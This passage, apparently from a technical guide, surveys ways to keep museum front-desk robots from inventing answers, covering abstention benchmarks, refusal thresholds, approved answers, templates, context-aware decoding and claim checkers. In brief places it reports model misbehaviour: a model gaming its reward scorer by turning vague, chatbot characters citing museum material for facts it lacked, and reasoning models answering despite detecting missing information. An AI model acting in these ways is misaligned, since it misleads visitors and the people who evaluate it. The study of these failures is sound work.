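A robot that refused half of all answerable questions would be close to useless. With other models, the check declined fewer answerable questions (14.4% with Llama 4 and 22.4% with Mistral Small) and still caught more than half of the unanswerable ones.

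Twin Worlds, Nguyen and colleagues' own method, replaces the names in the question and the text with invented ones, asks the model again, and translates any names in the new answer back. If the original answer came from the text, the new answer should match it. The method does this with three sets of names and declines to answer unless at least two of the new answers match the original.

In one example, the footballer Gareth Bale had spent much of his career as a winger, according to the text, and the question asked for his position in his final season. The sufficiency check scored the text and question just high enough to allow an answer. With invented names, the model answered "winger" in only one of three tries, so Twin Worlds declined.

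The comparison somewhat favours Twin Worlds, because Nguyen and colleagues tuned its threshold on 500 separate examples and generally ran published rival methods with their default settings. Twin Worlds depends on replacing names, and a question such as "Where are the toilets?" contains none. Getting three more answers from the model would also take time that a robot in conversation rarely has.

### How often models decline when they should

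*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether models decline to answer when they should. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. Others rested on a false premise or had no known answer.

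Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, with the ordinary models they came from. Surprisingly, reasoning training reduced declining by 24% on average. The reasoning models often wrote down doubts but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing detail.

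Two pairs of models are limited evidence for a general claim, but later work supports it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six pairs. Relative to how well they answered, the reasoning versions were worse at declining than the ordinary ones, and they wrote at length about questions they should have declined.

Part of the problem is that models can detect missing information and still not decline to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but fail to state this in their answers. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that after they trained a Qwen model on questions with missing premises, it detected the gap in 77.8% of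 unanswerable questions but declined to answer only 63.6% of them.

Gu and colleagues then trained models to write a verdict on whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if the verdict was no. The trained models declined nearly every time they had detected that something was missing. Most museums can't retrain a model, but they can ask for the verdict in a prompt. Xie and colleagues tried a version of this with six search-equipped models. It raised the rate of correctly declining from 50.2% to 61.5%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%.

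A robot could still use a reasoning model, since the amount of reasoning seems to matter less than the training. In Xie and colleagues' test, o4-mini correctly declined 46.6% of unanswerable questions at its lowest reasoning setting and 45.4% at its highest. Response time and cost rose much more sharply, which is a better reason to keep the setting low on a robot than the small drop in correct refusals.

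Models that plan a robot's actions have the same weakness. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, showed such models photographs of real scenes with 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out. Some referred to an object that wasn't there. Some didn't identify the object, such as "Move that over there". Others needed a sense the robot lacked, such as smell. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, declined 16.5%.

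Better prompts raised the Google robot model's rate of declining to as much as 93.6%, which is strong evidence against Baidya's claim that only further training can teach a model when to decline. But every instruction in the benchmark should be declined, so the benchmark doesn't measure how many sensible instructions the model would also decline with the improved prompt.

Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model declines. Xie and colleagues put up to eight questions before the one they were testing. GPT-4o-mini was less likely to decline an unanswerable question when it had just dealt with a series of answerable ones. A visitor who has had five good answers about the beam engine may therefore be at greater risk of getting an invented answer to the sixth question. Staff who test a robot should place some unanswerable questions late in a conversation.

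### When a database lookup fails

A robot may get live facts, such as today's closing time, from a database, and the lookup can fail. Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026), in *When the Database Fails*, tested how models respond when this happens. They took opening requests from two collections of dialogues about services such as hotels, trains and restaurants, then gave the model a valid result, an empty result, a result about the wrong kind of service, or an error message.

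They compared three prompts on six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The plain prompt only passed on the database's response. Another told the model not to invent anything and to admit failures. The "guided retry" prompt told the model to offer to relax the request after an empty result, check with the user after a mismatch, and apologise and ask the user to try again after an error. Despite the prompt's name, the software did not repeat the lookup.

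On MultiWOZ, which covers five kinds of service, the average hallucination rate was 30.5% with the plain prompt, 20.6% with the general warning and 15.3% with guided retry. On SGD, which covers 20 kinds, guided retry reduced the rate from 20.9% to 12.2%. The table breaks down the rates by type of failure.

| What the database returned | MultiWOZ, plain | MultiWOZ, guided retry | SGD, plain | SGD, guided retry |
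|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of service | 47.8 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 17.0 |
| Error message | 39.7 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 14.0 |
| Nothing | 34.3 | 26.3 | 23.0 | 18.0 |

Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues describe the 30.5% as the rate on failed lookups, but the figure matches the breakdown only if it also includes valid results, where no model invented anything. On failed lookups alone, the MultiWOZ rates average about 41% with the plain prompt and 20% with guided retry. Guided retry still halves the rate, but the remaining rate is higher than the headline figure for that prompt.

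The wrong kind of service, which the paper also calls the hardest case, was hardest with the plain prompt, but with guided retry the models did worst when the database returned nothing. An empty result is the closest match to a visitor asking about something that isn't on the sheet, and the prompt helped least in that case.

The benefit varied by model. DeepSeek-R1's invention rate on MultiWOZ fell from 37.8% to 5.8%, but Phi-3 did worse with guided retry (35.2%) than with the general warning (31.0%). All six models are small, and the rates are approximate because a program counted inventions by searching for telltale wording. Even so, a robot's software should tell the model whether a lookup succeeded, returned nothing or failed, and the prompt should include instructions for each case.

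### Choosing how strict to be

Any check that produces a score needs a threshold. Suppose visitors ask the front-desk robot 100 questions, and its sheet contains the answers to 70 of them. Any answer the robot gives to the other 30 counts as wrong. The check gives each question a score from 0 to 1, and the robot answers only if the score reaches the threshold. The numbers below are invented but show the usual pattern.

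| Outcome | Lenient threshold (0.3) | Strict threshold (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 64 | 54 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong answers to unanswerable questions | 15 | 4 |
| Needless refusals | 2 | 15 |
| Justified refusals | 15 | 26 |

The strict threshold prevents 14 wrong answers but also 10 correct ones. Which threshold is better again depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *L* points, the lenient robot scores 64 − 19*L* and the strict one 54 − 5*L*, so the strict robot scores higher when *L* is greater than 10/14, or about 0.7.

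For a question about how a hand loom works, *L* might be 0.5, and the lenient robot scores higher, 54.5 to 51.5. For a question about step-free routes, *L* might be 3, and the strict robot scores higher, 39 to 7. The museum can use both thresholds if its software first sorts questions by subject. If a needless refusal also annoys people, it should count as a loss too, which favours a more lenient threshold.

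A single score can hide this trade-off. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model looks far better when scored by wrong answers as a share of all questions (0.05% against 8%), but far worse when scored by correct answers (4.95% against 72%). The paper recommends reporting both coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In the museum example, the lenient robot has a coverage of 83% and a risk of 23%, and the strict one 59% and 8%.

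Zhang and colleagues also compared training the model to decline with using an adjustable threshold outside the model, applied to confidence in an answer it had already written. With a good measure of confidence, the two approaches were equally good at choosing what to withhold, and about 84% of the answers withheld by each would have been wrong. The trained model made fewer errors overall only because its training had also made it better at answering. A museum therefore loses little by keeping the decision outside the model, and it can change a threshold in an afternoon.

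### What the robot says instead of an answer

Baidya separates two situations that a simple refusal treats alike. Sometimes the visitor can supply what is missing, and the robot should ask for it. Sometimes nobody in the conversation has the information, and asking would waste the visitor's time. At the front desk, the replies might look like this:

| Situation | What the robot could say |
|---|---|
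| The sheet has nothing on the subject | "I don't have any information about toilets. The staff at the ticket desk can tell you." |
| The sheet answers part of the question | "There are two lifts beside the main stairs. I don't know whether they're working today, so please check at the ticket desk." |
| The transcript is empty or garbled | "Sorry, I didn't catch that. Could you say it again?" |
| The visitor may mean either of two things | "Do you mean the beam engine or the hand loom?" |
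| A lookup has failed | "I can't get today's closing time at the moment. We usually close at 17:00, but please check at the ticket desk." |

A refusal is more useful if it names the subject of the question. If the speech recogniser has turned "toilets" into "toys", a visitor who hears "I don't have any information about toys" can tell that the robot misheard. A general "I can't help with that" would leave them thinking the robot has no information about toilets.

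When the robot can't answer a question, it should say so before offering related information. "There's a café on the ground floor" is true, but as a reply to a question about toilets, it suggests that the toilets are there too.

It makes sense for the robot to ask a visitor to repeat a question once, perhaps twice. After that, noise or the visitor's accent is probably still causing recognition errors, and the robot should direct the visitor to staff. The sheet needs to list where staff are and at what hours, so that the robot doesn't send people to an unstaffed desk.

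### What refusals and errors cost

In *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material for an Interactive Museum Installation*, Engstrøm and Løvlie (2025) tested three ways of handling unanswerable questions at the Workers' Museum in Copenhagen. They used ChatGPT, with background material from the museum, to voice mannequins of nineteenth-century strikers. When the material had no answer, "Lars" had to give a stock reply asking the visitor to choose another subject. "Jørgen" had to steer the conversation to something the material covered. "Erik" had no instructions for such questions.

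Ten people, two of them museum educators, asked 108 questions. Most of them preferred Erik. Lars couldn't say what his favourite food was or whether he had any pets, and hearing the same reply repeatedly soon frustrated people. The educators had said beforehand that they were worried about misinformation, but they also much preferred Erik.

Engstrøm and Løvlie found no factual errors in the answers, but they found ten breaches of the instructions. In several sessions, a character attributed information to the museum's material that the material did not contain.

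The artist chatbot that the critic Anne Sophia Hermansen called "profoundly meaningless" in the Danish newspaper Weekendavisen had the same problem as Lars on a larger scale. A strict threshold does less harm at a front desk than in a character, but needless refusals would still be a problem. When Heisler and Becker-Asano asked museum visitors where the android Andrea would be useful, seven mentioned answering specific questions, the kind a strict threshold is likely to block.

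Errors also do harm, at least when people notice them. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 people talked and made joint decisions with a Pepper robot. Sometimes it gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. The errors reduced people's trust in the robot and its influence on their decisions, whether it gestured and nodded or stayed still.

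Those errors were immediately obvious, but the two people who believed the robot in *NarraGuide* had recognised their rock had no reason to trust it less. People answering a questionnaire at the front desk could therefore rate a robot that invents answers above an honest one.

There is less evidence on how people react when a robot admits that it doesn't know. The Copenhagen test measured which character people liked, not which one they would believe about a train time or a medicine. It also tested only one blunt refusal, repeated word for word. Visitors may respond much better to a refusal that names the subject and tells them where to ask, but that needs testing with real visitors.

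## Limiting what the model can generate

A sufficiency check can stop a robot from answering, but once a question passes, the model writes the reply word by word and can still add something the sheet doesn't support. An operator can limit what the model can write. Under the strictest limit, the model only chooses among answers that staff have already written. Looser limits let it quote the sheet or pick a sentence with a gap for software to fill. The loosest methods leave the model free to write, but change how the software picks each word or retrain the model.

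### Choosing among approved answers

Staff write an answer to each question they expect, and the model only picks one of those answers. The software can give the model a numbered list and accept only a number in return. The robot then speaks only sentences that staff have written, so it can't invent a location for the toilets.

A system limited to recorded answers can still pick the wrong one. In *Direct and Mediated Interaction with a Holocaust Survivor*, Lycan and Artstein (2019) studied a museum installation that answered questions with one of more than 1,600 video clips of the survivor Pinchas Gutter. Museum guides asked most of the questions in Illinois, while visitors in Washington spoke to the installation directly. Lycan rated about 2,000 responses from each museum, recorded in 2015 and 2016.

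| What the system did | Illinois | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Played a relevant clip | 1,411 | 1,268 |
| Played an irrelevant or barely relevant clip | 379 | 448 |
| Rightly said that it didn't understand | 163 | 243 |
| Said so although it had a suitable clip | 50 | 36 |

The system made errors in 21% of its responses in Illinois and 24% in Washington, nearly always by playing an unsuitable clip. A stricter threshold might have turned some of these mistakes into requests to rephrase the question. Mishearing probably caused only a small share of the errors, since the word error rate in earlier tests was about 5%.

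That system dates from before large language models, but a language model can make the same kind of mistake. *DuIVRS-2* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone system that calls businesses to confirm details such as opening hours for Baidu Maps. At each turn, a small model receives the conversation and a list of permitted replies, writes a short line of reasoning about what the person meant, and picks a reply. Annotators who checked a sample found no replies from outside the list, while a version that wrote its own replies hallucinated 1.30% of the time.

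However, annotators judged that only 77% of the replies suited the conversation. The other 23% were mostly approved sentences used in the wrong place, an error that the hallucination rate of 0% doesn't measure. In an earlier version of the system, leaving out the line of reasoning cut the share of correct replies from 68% to 39%. Even with it, the model took only about 130 milliseconds to respond, because it was small and ran on Baidu's own hardware.

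The list also needs an entry for declining, but the model may not choose it even when nothing else fits. In medical conversations run by Guo and colleagues, even GPT-5.2 abandoned "none of the above" on about three in ten exam questions.

An approved answer can sound very natural, since a person wrote it and may have recorded it. But it isn't adapted to the visitor's wording. Someone who asks whether a pushchair fits in the toilets will hear the general answer about toilets, and will hear it again if they rephrase.

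*The Impact of a Conversational Agent Avatar* (Wagner, Brown and colleagues, 2025) studied Ilse, an on-screen avatar that ran in an Ohio science museum in 2021, with software trained on a prepared set of questions. Across conversations with 118 visitors, 40% of its responses were accurate and on topic, 15% were completely off topic, and 25% were refusals or suggestions to ask something else. Visitors who received more good responses rated the experience more highly.

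Ilse did badly even though a research assistant stood beside it with cue cards and hints. Only 40 of the 1,097 remarks the researchers could classify were outside its prepared topics, so most of the trouble came from matching remarks to answers or from gaps within those topics. Current models would probably match remarks to answers much better. A sign with suggested questions would also help. Lycan and Artstein cite an earlier museum system where 30% of everything visitors said came from such a list.

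The main drawback is upkeep. *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs* (Gamber, 2025) reports that more than a dozen museums use recordings of survivors like Gutter, each prepared for well over 1,000 possible questions. A front-desk robot could manage with far fewer, but when the café moves, staff have to find and correct every answer that mentions it.

A language model can draft the answers in advance. *Robot Guide with Multi-Agent Control and Automatic Scenario Generation with LLM* (Moskovskaya and Moscowsky, 2026) describes a guide robot for a robotics laboratory in Moscow. A model turns a long description of each exhibit into a narrative for a given audience and adds gestures from a fixed list. The robot saves the result and performs it on the tour. If the connection fails, it plays the most suitable saved narrative, and it always has a manually written one in reserve.

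The two researchers present full automation as an advantage. Their experiments measured gestures and movement, not the accuracy of the narratives. A museum could easily have a curator read each narrative before the robot saves it, which would catch invented details while nobody is waiting for a reply.

### Quoting the sheet

If the robot quotes from a sheet, staff maintain that one sheet instead of a list of answers. The model returns the number of the line that answers the question, and the software reads that line aloud. The software can also enforce quoting as the model writes by blocking every word that wouldn't continue a passage from the sheet. After "two lifts beside", for example, it would allow only "the main stairs".

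An exact quotation from the supplied sheet can still be a false answer. For example, a visitor might ask where the toilets are and the robot might reply "on the ground floor", quoting the café's entry. A quotation can also leave out a condition later in the sentence, such as "except on Mondays". Reading out whole sentences reduces both risks, because the visitor hears what the sentence is about and any conditions it contains.

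*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule to test whether a passage supports a short answer. The answer passes if its words occur in the passage as an unbroken sequence, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. On ordinary reading questions, 82 to 86% of the models' answers passed, and these were more accurate than the rest. But "yes" and "no" always pass, so the rule cannot filter out unsupported answers to a visitor's question such as "Is the café upstairs?"

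Restricting a model to quotes also rules out answers that need a small step of reasoning. In Addlesee's hospital and finance tests, 30% of the answers did not appear word for word in the text. If a visitor asked whether the museum is open at six, a robot that could only quote would give the opening hours and leave the visitor to work out the answer.

How natural a quotation sounds depends on how the sheet is written. "Lifts (2): adj. main stairs" is fine on paper but sounds odd when spoken. If staff write the sheet in short, complete sentences that make sense on their own, the robot can read them out unchanged.

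### Filling slots in a template

A template is a sentence with one or more gaps, such as "The museum closes at [closing time] today." The model picks the template, and the software fills the gaps from a database. When the closing time changes, staff update one entry, and every template that uses it gets the new time.

The software should fill the gap in a template such as "The toilets are [location]", because the model could easily invent a location. Developers can force a model to produce output in a fixed format, which guarantees that the gap contains a location but not that the location is right. If the database has no value, the software should switch to a refusal.

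The model can still choose the wrong template and give the museum's closing time when the visitor asked for the café's. If each template names its subject, the visitor can notice the mistake. The value may also be out of date, as with any other use of the database.

Templates work well for answers like RoboCafé's about orders, which the software took directly from its own records. Visitors don't mind hearing times and prices in the same wording each day. Templates are less suitable for explaining a tide-predicting machine. In some languages, the words around a gap also have to change to match the number or noun that fills it.

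### Changing how the model picks each word

Prepared wording can't cover everything, so a robot that discusses exhibits has to let the model write freely. Software can still favour words that come from the sheet. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced a method called context-aware decoding, which runs the same model twice for each word, once with the supplied context and once with only the question. It then gives every possible next word a score:

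*score = p(word with context)^(1 + a) / p(word without context)^a*

Here *p* is the probability the model gives the word, and *a* sets the strength of the adjustment. Dividing each score by their total turns the scores back into probabilities. If *a* is 0, the probabilities don't change.

Suppose a visitor asks when the museum closes. The sheet says 17:00, but the model learned in training that museums often close at 18:00. Without the sheet, the model assigns a probability of 0.20 to 17:00 and 0.80 to 18:00. With the sheet, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, so the wrong time is still more likely.

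With *a* = 1, the score for 17:00 is 0.45² / 0.20 = 1.01, and the score for 18:00 is 0.55² / 0.80 = 0.38. Dividing each score by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The correct time, 17:00, becomes more likely because the sheet raised its probability from 0.20 to 0.45. The table shows the effect of other values of *a*.

| *a* | Probability of 17:00 | Probability of 18:00 |
|---|---|---|
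| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Shi and colleagues used a value of 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts. In one test, they replaced the answer in a passage with another name and counted how often a model gave the new name. The method raised this rate from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA-30B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. For the larger of the FLAN-T5 models tested, which had been, the rate rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and accuracy on the unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

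Most robots today use models that follow instructions much better than either of those models. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, leading models already repeated a false sentence nearly every time, so the method has little to correct. The method is more useful for a small model that runs on the robot itself.

### Later versions of context-aware decoding

With a fixed *a*, context-aware decoding adjusts every word, including words the model already had right. Lee and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions a basketball team's two longest winning streaks and then gives the longest as 111 games. The model correctly answered "111" when asked how many games in a row the team had won, but it answered "two" with context-aware decoding. Across their ordinary passages, the method turned 12.2% of correct answers into wrong ones.

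Later methods try to adjust only when necessary. AdaCAD (2025) sets *a* separately for each word, based on how much the two sets of probabilities differ. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) instead uses the model's attention patterns to predict whether a sentence involves a conflict.

Lee and colleagues' Accept-or-Repair method first lets the model answer normally and keeps the answer if its words occur in the passage. Otherwise, it asks the model for an answer from memory and generates up to two replacements with contrastive methods like context-aware decoding. It returns the first replacement that passes the test, and rejects any that repeat the answer from memory when the passage favours a different answer.

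The table gives average scores out of 100 for six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The last column shows how much text the models processed compared with normal generation.

| Method | Passages that contradict training | Ordinary passages | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal generation | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Strict prompt | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
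| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding | 60.6 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Accept-or-Repair was the only method to improve clearly on both kinds of passage. Adding a third attempt, in which the model could only copy a span of the passage, raised its overall average by another 1.2 points, so quoting and altered decoding work well together. Context-aware decoding was also sensitive to the choice of model, and scored below normal generation on two others, OLMo-2-13B and Yi-1.5-9B.

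*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) tries to prevent supplied text that adds nothing from overturning a correct answer the model learned in training. When the model's probabilities with and without the text are close, and the model is confident without it, the method uses the answer the model would have given without the text. This makes sense for a date in world history, but what a model learned in training is of little use when a visitor asks where this museum's toilets are. The method used contrastive scoring for only 1 to 2% of tokens, and most of the benefit came from choosing which of the two sets of probabilities to follow.

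Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* that these methods assume the supplied context is right. When a passage was wrong and the model had learned the correct answer, existing methods preserved that answer less than 6% of the time. Their method raised this to between 16% and 33% by adjusting towards whichever source made the model more confident.

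At a front desk, the assumption is usually reasonable, but it makes an out-of-date closing time on the sheet even harder to override. Jiang and colleagues also show mathematically that strong adjustment can distort the length of an answer, because it also rescores the decision to stop. A robot might then break off early or ramble.

### Why altered decoding does little for a missing answer

Context-aware decoding amplifies any difference the sheet makes to the model's probabilities. If the sheet has no bearing on where the toilets are, the probabilities are the same with and without it. Shi and colleagues note in a footnote that the formula then changes nothing, so a model that would have invented directions still will.

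A related line on the sheet can make an unsupported answer more likely. Suppose that without the sheet, the model is equally likely to put the toilets on the ground floor or upstairs, and the entry about the café raises the probability of "ground floor" to 0.60. With *a* = 1, the formula raises it further, to 0.69, although the entry is no evidence of where the toilets are.

The method can also weaken an instruction to decline. Suppose both runs include the instruction. Without a sheet, the model clearly has no information, so it declines with a probability of 0.90. With a sheet full of other facts, it declines with a probability of 0.60 and otherwise invents a location. Because the sheet makes declining less likely, the formula lowers that probability further, to 0.20. If only the run with the sheet includes the instruction, the formula instead makes declining more likely, though the robot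 might then refuse questions it could answer.

These numbers are invented, but *Lost in Contrast* (2026) reports the same problem in models that answer questions about photographs. With the usual contrastive method, the models almost never declined to answer. When both runs included an instruction to decline, the contrast removed refusals that the model should have kept.

Accept-or-Repair doesn't solve the problem either, because it returns an unsupported answer if none of its attempts passes the test. A robot should decline to answer instead. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) comes closer by weighting each retrieved document according to how well it can answer the question. This helps when one of several passages has the answer, but not when none of them does.

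### What altered decoding costs

The second run adds a modest amount of computing because it leaves out the sheet. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) gives the total text processed as the length of the context plus twice the length of the question and answer. For a sheet of 500 tokens, a question of 20 and an answer of 30, that is 600 tokens instead of 550, or 9% more. Methods that put a different passage in the second run process about twice as much text as normal generation.

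The greater obstacle is that many commercial services return only finished text, while the software needs the probabilities of all the likely next words from both runs before it can choose each word. Tao and Agrawal could not run any of these decoding methods on GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2 for this reason. An operator who rents a model can still use the idea behind Accept-or-Repair by checking the answer against the sheet and, if it fails, asking again with a stricter prompt. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this scored 3 points below the full method but beat all the other methods they compared.

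### Steering the model's internal activity

Engineers can also intervene before the model produces any probabilities. In a common form of steering, they average the model's internal activity over prompts where it followed the context, then subtract its average activity over prompts where it answered from training. Adding the difference to the model's activity during generation should push it towards its context.

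*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using programming tasks and questions about capitals and Olympic winners. Steering improved on a random baseline by at most 12.6%, and the gain varied with model size, task and steering direction. Switching off individual neurons, as Tighidet and colleagues did, also has only a small effect.

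Attention heads can also swap roles when the wording changes, so steering is still a research tool. It adds almost no delay, but it requires full access to the model and new experiments for each model. Like context-aware decoding, it mainly helps when the context conflicts with what the model learned in training, rather than when the context lacks the answer.

### Training the model to keep to its context

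Training changes the model itself, so the robot needs no extra step during the conversation. One approach uses preference pairs, where each example has a sheet, a question and two answers, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. If the sheet doesn't mention toilets, the better answer to a question about them would be "I don't have any information about toilets" and the worse one would be an invented location. The examples also need to include questions that the sheet does answer, with a refusal as the worse answer, or the model may learn to refuse everything.

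With reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score might be 1 for a grounded answer, 0 for declining and −3 for an unsupported claim, so the operator can directly set the penalty for guessing. But the model may learn to exploit weaknesses in the scoring program, for example by becoming vague if the program misses vague claims.

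A model can also learn from a stronger one, a method called distillation. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) used both a strong and a weak teacher to train a Qwen3 model on 8,080 reading-comprehension questions and a Llama model on 16,359. The passages lacked the answers to 27% of the Qwen3 questions and 50% of the Llama questions.

On 11,873 test questions, the trained models correctly declined 71.59% and 73.04% of the unanswerable ones, but still answered more than a quarter of them. Their rates of correct refusal were 1.73 and 2.46 percentage points higher than that of the best competing distillation method, and also higher than that of the strong teacher.

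In the same experiment, training with a competing method made the Llama model begin its reasoning with the wrong character, which broke the required format and ruined its results. Because training can damage a model in this way, anyone who trains a robot's model should test it again on small talk, other languages and questions it used to answer well.

Training works best on a narrow task with plenty of data. Zhang and colleagues at Baidu first trained a small model on 5,000 dialogues based on years of phone logs, then added 5,000 more in each further round, with people correcting doubtful cases. The model's share of correct replies rose from 68% to 77%, while GPT-4o scored 67% without this training. The whole process cost less than 10,000 yuan. The small model only had to choose replies in these calls, so it didn't matter much if it got worse at other tasks.

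A museum rarely has years of logs. It also should not train a model on its opening hours, because it would have to retrain the model whenever they changed. Training the model to use whatever sheet it receives would be better, but the museum would still have to repeat the training when it moved to a new model.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the operator controls | Main cost | Added delay | Access to the model |
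|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved answers | Every word | Writing and updating the answers | Little with a small model | None |
| Quoting | The source of every word | A sheet written to be read aloud | Little | None for line numbers; word probabilities to enforce it during writing |
| Templates | The wording and the source of each value | Templates and a reliable database | Little | None |
| Context-aware decoding | How strongly the context counts | Running and tuning an open model | A second, shorter run for each word | Word probabilities |
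| Steering | A push towards the context | Experiments on each model | Almost none | Internal activity |
| Training | The model's general habits | Examples, computing and new tests | None | Weights, or a provider's training service |

A museum that rents its model can use approved answers, templates and quoting by line number straight away. These are also the methods that give firm guarantees about wording, though none guarantees that the robot has understood the question. For most front desks, the other methods are worth considering only if the robot already runs an open model.

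The museum can also vary the method by subject. It could use approved answers for step-free routes and emergencies, templates for times and prices, and freely generated answers for the loom and the beam engine. Software would have to sort each question by subject first, and should default to the stricter method when the subject is unclear.

Engstrøm and Løvlie doubt that designers can make it safe for a model to write freely. In *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material*, they suggest steering conversations towards personal stories, or telling visitors that the answers may be wrong and inviting them to think critically. That is a reasonable approach for a mannequin of a nineteenth-century striker, but an invitation to think critically does little to help a visitor who needs to find the lift.

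## Checking an answer before the robot speaks it

A museum that lets the model write freely about the beam engine can still check each answer before the speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The software splits the model's draft into single claims. A support checker, a model that checks whether a text supports a claim, then compares each claim with the supplied context. Depending on the results, the robot speaks the draft, a repaired version or a refusal. Checkers catch most unsupported answers, but they also block good ones, and the visitor has to wait while they run.

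### One answer with three claims

Suppose a visitor at the front desk says, "Is there a café? I've got a pushchair." The model drafts this reply: "Yes, there's a café on the ground floor. It's open until 17:00. There are two lifts beside the main stairs."

| Claim | What the sheet has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There is a café on the ground floor | The same fact | Supported |
| The café is open until 17:00 | The museum's closing time, but no café hours | Unsupported |
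| There are two lifts beside the main stairs | The same fact | Supported |

In the second claim, the software has replaced "it" with "the café". Without that change, a checker could match "It's open until 17:00" with the museum's hours and pass it. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small support checkers, found that such rewriting didn't improve results on its benchmark, perhaps because models can often infer what a pronoun refers to. They are more likely to get it wrong when a sheet lists opening hours for one place but not another.

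Splitting sentences into separate facts also brought little benefit in that paper. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points, lowered the best small checker's by 1.4, and multiplied the time and cost by two to four. The main reason to split a robot's answers is to find which part needs repair. The software could save time by checking whole sentences first and splitting only those that fail.

The software also needs rules on what counts as a claim. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, exempts courtesies, the current date, and anything that follows from the data, such as an arrival time worked out from a departure time and a duration. Those exemptions would suit a museum. But the test also exempts reasonable general knowledge, such as standard check-in times, and at the front desk that could let the café's invented closing time pass. The software should also check a promise such as "I'll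 let the café know you're coming" against the capability statement, even though it sounds like a courtesy.

Only some of the conversation can serve as evidence for an answer. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that wrongly flagged an email address the user had supplied because it wasn't in the retrieved documents. A visitor's words can support a claim about the visitor, such as having a pushchair, but not one about the museum. The robot's earlier answers shouldn't count as evidence, though the checker still needs to see them to work out what words such as "it" refer to.

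### Speaking, repairing or replacing the draft

If every claim passes, the robot speaks the draft. If a side detail fails, the software can delete it. In the café example, deletion leaves two true and grounded sentences. But a visitor who knows the museum closes at 17:00 may assume the café does too, so adding "I don't know when it closes" would be better. If the failed claim was the answer to the visitor's question, the software should replace the whole draft with a refusal.

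Another option is to have a model rewrite the draft. Anaokar and colleagues tried this with a chatbot on Indian consumer law, built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. In simulated conversations, the basic chatbot produced 0.82 hallucinations per reply. Having the model edit each draft lowered this to 0.45. Splitting the draft into claims, checking each claim and writing a new reply lowered it to 0.59 and took four model calls per reply, compared with three for editing.

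The full procedure therefore did worse than a single edit by this measure, though it left hallucinations in fewer conversations (50% against 57%). Each percentage appears to come from only 30 conversations, so neither method is clearly better. The team also counted hallucinations with its own automatic checker, which often raises false alarms. Still, the comparison shows that some unsupported claims remain after rewriting, so the software should check the rewritten answer too.

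### Small checkers

Many small checkers come from research on entailment, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. Training them takes many examples of claims that a document almost supports. These are expensive to collect by hand, so *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to generate them.

One of the two methods for creating the checker's training data gives GPT-4 a claim and has it write two sentences that support the claim only when taken together. For "The café is on the ground floor", these might be "The café is next to the hand loom" and "The hand loom is on the ground floor". GPT-4 then writes a document containing both sentences, which supports the claim, and another with one left out, which doesn't. To tell them apart, the checker has to learn to combine facts and notice when one is missing. The other method starts with real documents and removes sentences one at a time.

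The best *MiniCheck* model has 770 million parameters and was trained on 14,000 such examples plus 21,000 from an existing entailment collection. Across ten datasets, it scored 74.7% in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims it passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 75.3%, but checking the 13,000 test claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with the small model.

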